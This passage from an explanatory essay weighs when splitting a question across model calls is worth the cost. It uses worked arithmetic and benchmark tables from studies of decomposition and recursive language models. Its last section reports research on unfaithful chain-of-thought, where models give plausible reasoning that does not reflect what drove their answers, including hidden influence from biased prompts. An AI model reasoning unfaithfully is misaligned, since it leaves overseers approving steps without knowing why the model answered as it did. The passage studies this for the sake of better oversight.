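If both answers are equally likely to be right, the left side is zero and H should split only to save work, as in the break-even condition. If nobody can answer directly, H should split when *qV* is greater than *S*.

Suppose a direct forecast of ridership takes 40 hours and is good enough 60% of the time, while splitting the task takes 70 hours and raises that to 80%. The extra 30 hours add 20 percentage points, so splitting is worthwhile only if a good enough forecast is worth more than 150 hours of work.

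The answer can change once H has found a split. If finding it took 20 of the 70 hours, H has already spent those hours and now has to choose between 50 more hours with the split and 40 without it. Suppose the forecast is worth 100 hours, so that a 20-point gain is worth 20 hours. Looking for the split was not worthwhile, because finding and using it takes 30 hours more than working without it. But now that H has found it, using it adds only ten hours, so H should go ahead.

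H can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop searching. Suppose the current split needs another 50 hours, and five more hours of searching have a 20% chance of finding one that needs only 20. The search then saves six hours on average and takes five, so it is worth doing. If it fails, H has reason to think that a better split is less likely than it seemed. If the chance drops to 15%, another five-hour search would save only 4.5 hours on average, and H should stop.

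### Deciding also takes work

H doesn't know *p*, *q* or *S* in advance, and estimating them can take a lot of work. Suppose splitting saves 20 hours on half of a team's questions and wastes 20 hours on the other half. Predicting perfectly which questions to split would save an average of ten hours per question compared with always splitting or never splitting. Predictions that are right 75% of the time would save five. If each of those predictions takes six hours to make, the team would do better to always split or never split.

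The team also has to decide whether to split at every question in the tree. Taking six minutes to decide adds 0.1% to the time spent on a 100-hour question, but 40% to the time spent on a 15-minute one. So it makes sense to answer all questions below a certain size directly, without considering whether to split them. Many sorting programs similarly switch to a simpler method when the list gets short.

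A developer can avoid these decisions by fixing the split, or the number of levels, in advance. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fixed plan saves the model the work of planning, makes its results less variable, and lets people add checks for the model's known mistakes. But a fixed plan can't adapt to the question, as a plan made by the model can, though the model may leave out a necessary step or add irrelevant ones.

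A fixed depth also limits what recursion can do in principle. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion with a constant number of levels can't solve more kinds of problems than one model that manages its own context well, for example by repeatedly summarising it. Recursion becomes more powerful only if the depth can grow with the problem. In the design that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, each call can solve its part or make further calls, so some branches can go deeper than others.

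### Trying the whole question first

H can also answer every question directly and split only when the answer fails a check. If the check takes *k* and never makes a mistake, this takes *D* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average. Splitting at once takes *S*, so trying a direct answer first saves work when

*p* > (*D* + *k*)/*S*.

If answering directly takes ten hours, checking the answer takes two, and splitting the task takes 60, a direct attempt is worthwhile when it succeeds more than 20% of the time. The longer the split takes, the lower that threshold is.

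The check on direct answers is the weak point. If direct answers are right 60% of the time and the check misses half of the wrong ones, 20% of all questions get a wrong answer that nobody tries to improve. The check is most likely to miss wrong answers on the questions that amplification is for, because people can't easily tell whether those answers are right.

A failed attempt also doesn't show why X failed. A split may help if X lost track of a long document, but if X doesn't know a fact, the split will probably produce a subquestion that X can't answer either. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting doesn't supply the missing knowledge but helps models say that they don't know. This is still useful in training because it keeps X from learning a false answer. Its main experiments used splits that people had checked. In a separate test, a strong open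 model usually wrote usable splits, but weaker models were less dependable.

### Choosing a method for each question

Another approach is to have a model look at each question and choose how to handle it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tested such a selector. They sorted existing methods by six features:

- whether the model plans everything first or chooses each step as it goes
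- whether it works in one call or several
- whether the subtasks form a list or a graph, in which some don't depend on each other
- whether it writes the plan in code or in words
- whether it picks subtasks from a fixed menu
- whether it uses outside tools

Their experiments varied the first three features, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In one method the model gave only an answer, and in another it reasoned step by step in a single call. In a third, ReAct, it alternated between choosing a subtask and doing it. In the last two methods in the table below, it wrote a plan, as a list or as a graph, and then carried out each subtask in a separate call. Another one-call method, in which the model wrote a plan and then followed it, did about as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

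The tasks were school maths, difficult competition maths, short programs, stories that had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table gives each score with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Task | Answer only | Step by step | ReAct | List plan | Graph plan | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
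| School maths | 33.1 (106) | 93.2 (396) | 91.7 (2,700) | 92.3 (2,443) | 90.7 (1,943) | 93.6 (517) |
| Competition maths | 17.0 (240) | 50.7 (890) | 44.8 (5,866) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.1 (4,330) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| Programs | 84.7 (328) | 86.3 (725) | 90.1 (3,422) | 83.2 (7,887) | 84.0 (3,857) | 88.5 (846) |
| Stories, 5 questions | 47.0 (497) | 49.8 (591) | 62.0 (3,552) | 62.8 (8,630) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
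| Stories, 10 questions | 51.5 (721) | 51.2 (816) | 63.0 (4,966) | 54.2 (18,784) | 64.1 (6,596) | 55.7 (1,462) |
| Wikipedia questions | 60.5 (1,349) | 63.0 (1,467) | 53.5 (5,181) | 63.2 (8,255) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |

Splitting sometimes scored lower than even a direct answer. On the programs, the list plan used 24 times as many tokens as a direct answer and scored slightly lower, though the percentages fit a difference of only two programs, 109 against 111 correct out of 131. The gap is clearer on the Wikipedia questions, where ReAct scored seven points lower than a direct answer and used almost four times as many tokens. In a separate test of role-play, the list plan used 46 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and another model graded it slightly lower, at 7.46 instead of 7.62 out of 10.

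Answering without any reasoning is a weak baseline on maths, so the comparison with step-by-step reasoning matters more. On school maths, no method with several calls beat step-by-step reasoning. On competition maths, the list plan gained 1.4 points but used 12 times as many tokens. Several calls helped most with the stories, where the graph plan scored 13 to 15 points higher than step-by-step reasoning. The story tasks split well because the model can answer each trivia question without knowing the others.

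When Liu and colleagues tried nine combinations of three Qwen2.5 models on competition maths, a larger model also helped more in carrying out the subtasks than in planning them. They recommend using the stronger model for the subtasks and a basic one for the plan. This would lower *F*, at least where the ways to split a problem are as familiar as they are in maths.

### What the selector saved

The selector is an ordinary prompted model with no special training. The prompt describes the six methods and asks whether the task is logical, needs repeated attempts, or requires gathering many ideas. After the chosen method runs, a model rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, starting with a direct answer and moving on to methods that need more computation.

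The selector used about a quarter as many tokens as the highest-scoring method on the programs and the Wikipedia questions, and scored 1.5 points lower on the programs and 0.3 points lower on the questions. On the stories with ten trivia questions, it also saved most of the tokens but scored 8.4 points below the graph plan. Across the tasks, about 85% of its final answers came from low-token methods that reason within one call. It probably accepted single-call answers for many stories that separate calls would have improved.

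The savings look too large, however, because the reported figures seem to leave out selecting and checking. The system averaged 1.14 calls on the Wikipedia questions, but choosing a method, running it and rating the result should take at least three calls. A direct answer took 1,349 tokens, most of them presumably for reading the passages. If the selector and the checker each read the passages too, the total would rise from 1,640 tokens to about 4,300, and the saving over the graph plan would fall from three quarters to about a third. On a school maths question, choosing a method could easily take as much work as answering.

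Liu and colleagues also removed the selector and started every program with a direct answer, moving to other methods only after a failed check. This version used 36% fewer tokens and solved 86.6% of the problems instead of 88.5%. Keeping the selector but removing the check lowered the score to 86.0%. Judging by the percentages, the full system probably ran on 131 problems and the reduced versions on 164, so differences of two points are not reliable. The test gives little reason to use a selector when a good check is available.

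Training a selector could make it more accurate, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The developer would train it only once, so the training would count toward *G*, but the selector would still have to run on every question.

### Letting the model split its input in code

The recursive language models that Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab introduced in *Recursive Language Models* choose their splits while they work. The software gives the model the length of the input but not the text. The model then writes code to print a few lines, search for keywords or cut the text into pieces, and can base each new call on the replies to earlier ones.

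Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls. They also tested a version that could run code but couldn't call another model. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code only | Code and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a software repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
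| Facts spread over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (input too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classifying and counting list entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.5 ($0.43) |
| Finding matching pairs in a list | 32,000 | below 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the repository and the documents, most of the gain came from searching the text with code, and calling another model added only three or four points. The calls mattered more for the lists, because the model had to understand every entry and keywords are a poor substitute for understanding. With Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, the calls lowered the repository score from 66 to 56 and raised the average cost from $0.18 to $0.92.

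A GPT-5 system that repeatedly summarised its input scored 46 on counting and almost zero on finding pairs. One level of calls did much better, even though a theorem shows that a fixed depth of calls has no advantage over good context management. The theorem describes what an ideal model could do, but real summaries leave out details that these tasks need.

### When recursion goes on too long

The median GPT-5 run with recursion was cheaper than the median run without it, not counting the document task, which was too long for GPT-5 alone. But the average was higher, because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer, and many of these cost far more than any direct call. On the counting task, the standard deviation was $0.85, about twice the average cost. If, for example, 90 runs cost $0.10 each and ten cost $3, the median is $0.10, but a developer with thousands of questions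 would pay about $0.39 per question, the average.

Sometimes the model kept going after it had the answer. On one pairs question, Qwen3-Coder worked out the answer, started again five times to confirm it, and then returned a different, wrong answer. Without a warning in its prompt, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues added a few sentences telling it to put more text into each call. They also suggest time limits for runs that go on too long. Both measures take far less work than estimating the value of every call.

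Adding more levels didn't have a consistent effect. When Qwen3-Coder's calls could make further calls, its score rose from about 45 to 68 on the documents but fell from 48 to 26 on the counting task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's lower average at greater depths to mistakes in its code, which further calls repeat. Greater depth helped GPT-5 on the pairs task. The best number of levels therefore depends on both the task and how well the model writes code.

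Using input length to decide when to split takes less computation, because the software can measure the length before the model runs. GPT-5 alone did slightly better on short inputs, while recursion was consistently ahead above about 16,000 tokens, so a developer could turn recursion off below that length.

But the threshold for one model may be wrong for another. Wang ran a version of the counting task with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2, an open model that handles long texts well, scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 with one level of recursion and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 seemed to improve from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but the zero is misleading because the model had found the answers and given them in long explanations instead of the required format. With only 20 questions and one run per setting, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop for Kimi K2 is large.

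### Models that already reason at length

A model that reasons at length before answering may already split the problem as it goes. If so, splitting the task into separate calls is worthwhile only if it adds something that one long pass does not.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-Mini, a set of difficult problems made of many linked subproblems. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, the same model with one level of recursion, and a version whose prompt also explained how to split the problems.

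| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursion | With recursion and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The hints told the model to list the subproblems and their connections, solve each in a separate call, and check every answer before using it. Without this advice, recursion made results in maths and computer science much worse. People had therefore already worked out part of how to split the problems, and the model only had to apply their method to each one. The large gains in logic and chess without hints may come more from running code than from splitting, since a program can search through possible moves.

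These results show that a model that reasons at length can still gain from explicit splitting, at least on problems built from separate parts. They don't show that it gains at the same budget, because a recursive run can use many more calls. When Tran and Kiela held the number of thinking tokens equal, single agents did slightly better than teams, but the questions were much shorter. Together, the two studies suggest that separate calls are worth trying when a problem has many parts and somebody knows how to divide it. For a short question, letting the model think longer is probably better.

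### Paying for reasoning that people can check

Splitting can also make a model easier to supervise, so a developer might split a task even if the answers are somewhat worse. A model's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. If the reasoning is unfaithful, people can approve every step and still not know why the model gave its answer.

The Anthropic paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In the first, the model reasoned step by step as usual. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in isolation, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from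 four collections.

| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to added mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt was biased (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

If an answer stays the same when someone cuts the reasoning short or adds mistakes to it, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning, so higher sensitivity to these changes is a sign of faithfulness. The last measure is how much the model's answers change because of an influence that it doesn't mention, such as a user's suggestion that answer B is right. A copy that receives only "When did the band form?" isn't exposed to the suggestion. However, the model receives the original question, including the suggestion, when it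 combines the answers, so some influence remains.

Writing subquestions in one context made the model rely more on its stated steps but left it more open to bias than ordinary reasoning did. Answering subquestions in isolation seems to protect against bias, but it can also lower accuracy because a copy of the model without the original question may lack useful context. On elementary science questions, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model reached by answering directly after seeing some examples.

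Whether isolated subquestions are worth the loss of 4.2 points of accuracy depends on how people use the reasoning. Out of 1,000 answers, about 140 are wrong with ordinary reasoning and 182 with isolated subquestions. If reviewers catch 10% of the mistakes in ordinary reasoning, 126 remain. They would have to catch about 31% of the mistakes with isolated subquestions to leave the same number. Clearer reasoning might make that possible, but these measures of faithfulness don't test whether people find more mistakes.

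Later studies found that unfaithful reasoning is still a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be reasoning faithfully in both cases. Rates of unfaithfulness ranged from almost zero to 13%.

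*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined the individual reasoning steps of 16 models on maths and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, depended more on what they wrote. A mode that merely produces more thinking text may not increase this dependence. On the positive-or-negative task, only 1.4% of the steps were necessary in Grok-4's reasoning mode, a smaller share than in its ordinary mode.

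*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still lists answering subproblems separately as one remedy. But the 4.2-point loss and the gain in faithfulness both come from a 2023 model. If a newer model already relies on its written steps, isolating the subquestions would improve faithfulness less, while the copies answering them would still lack the context of the original question.
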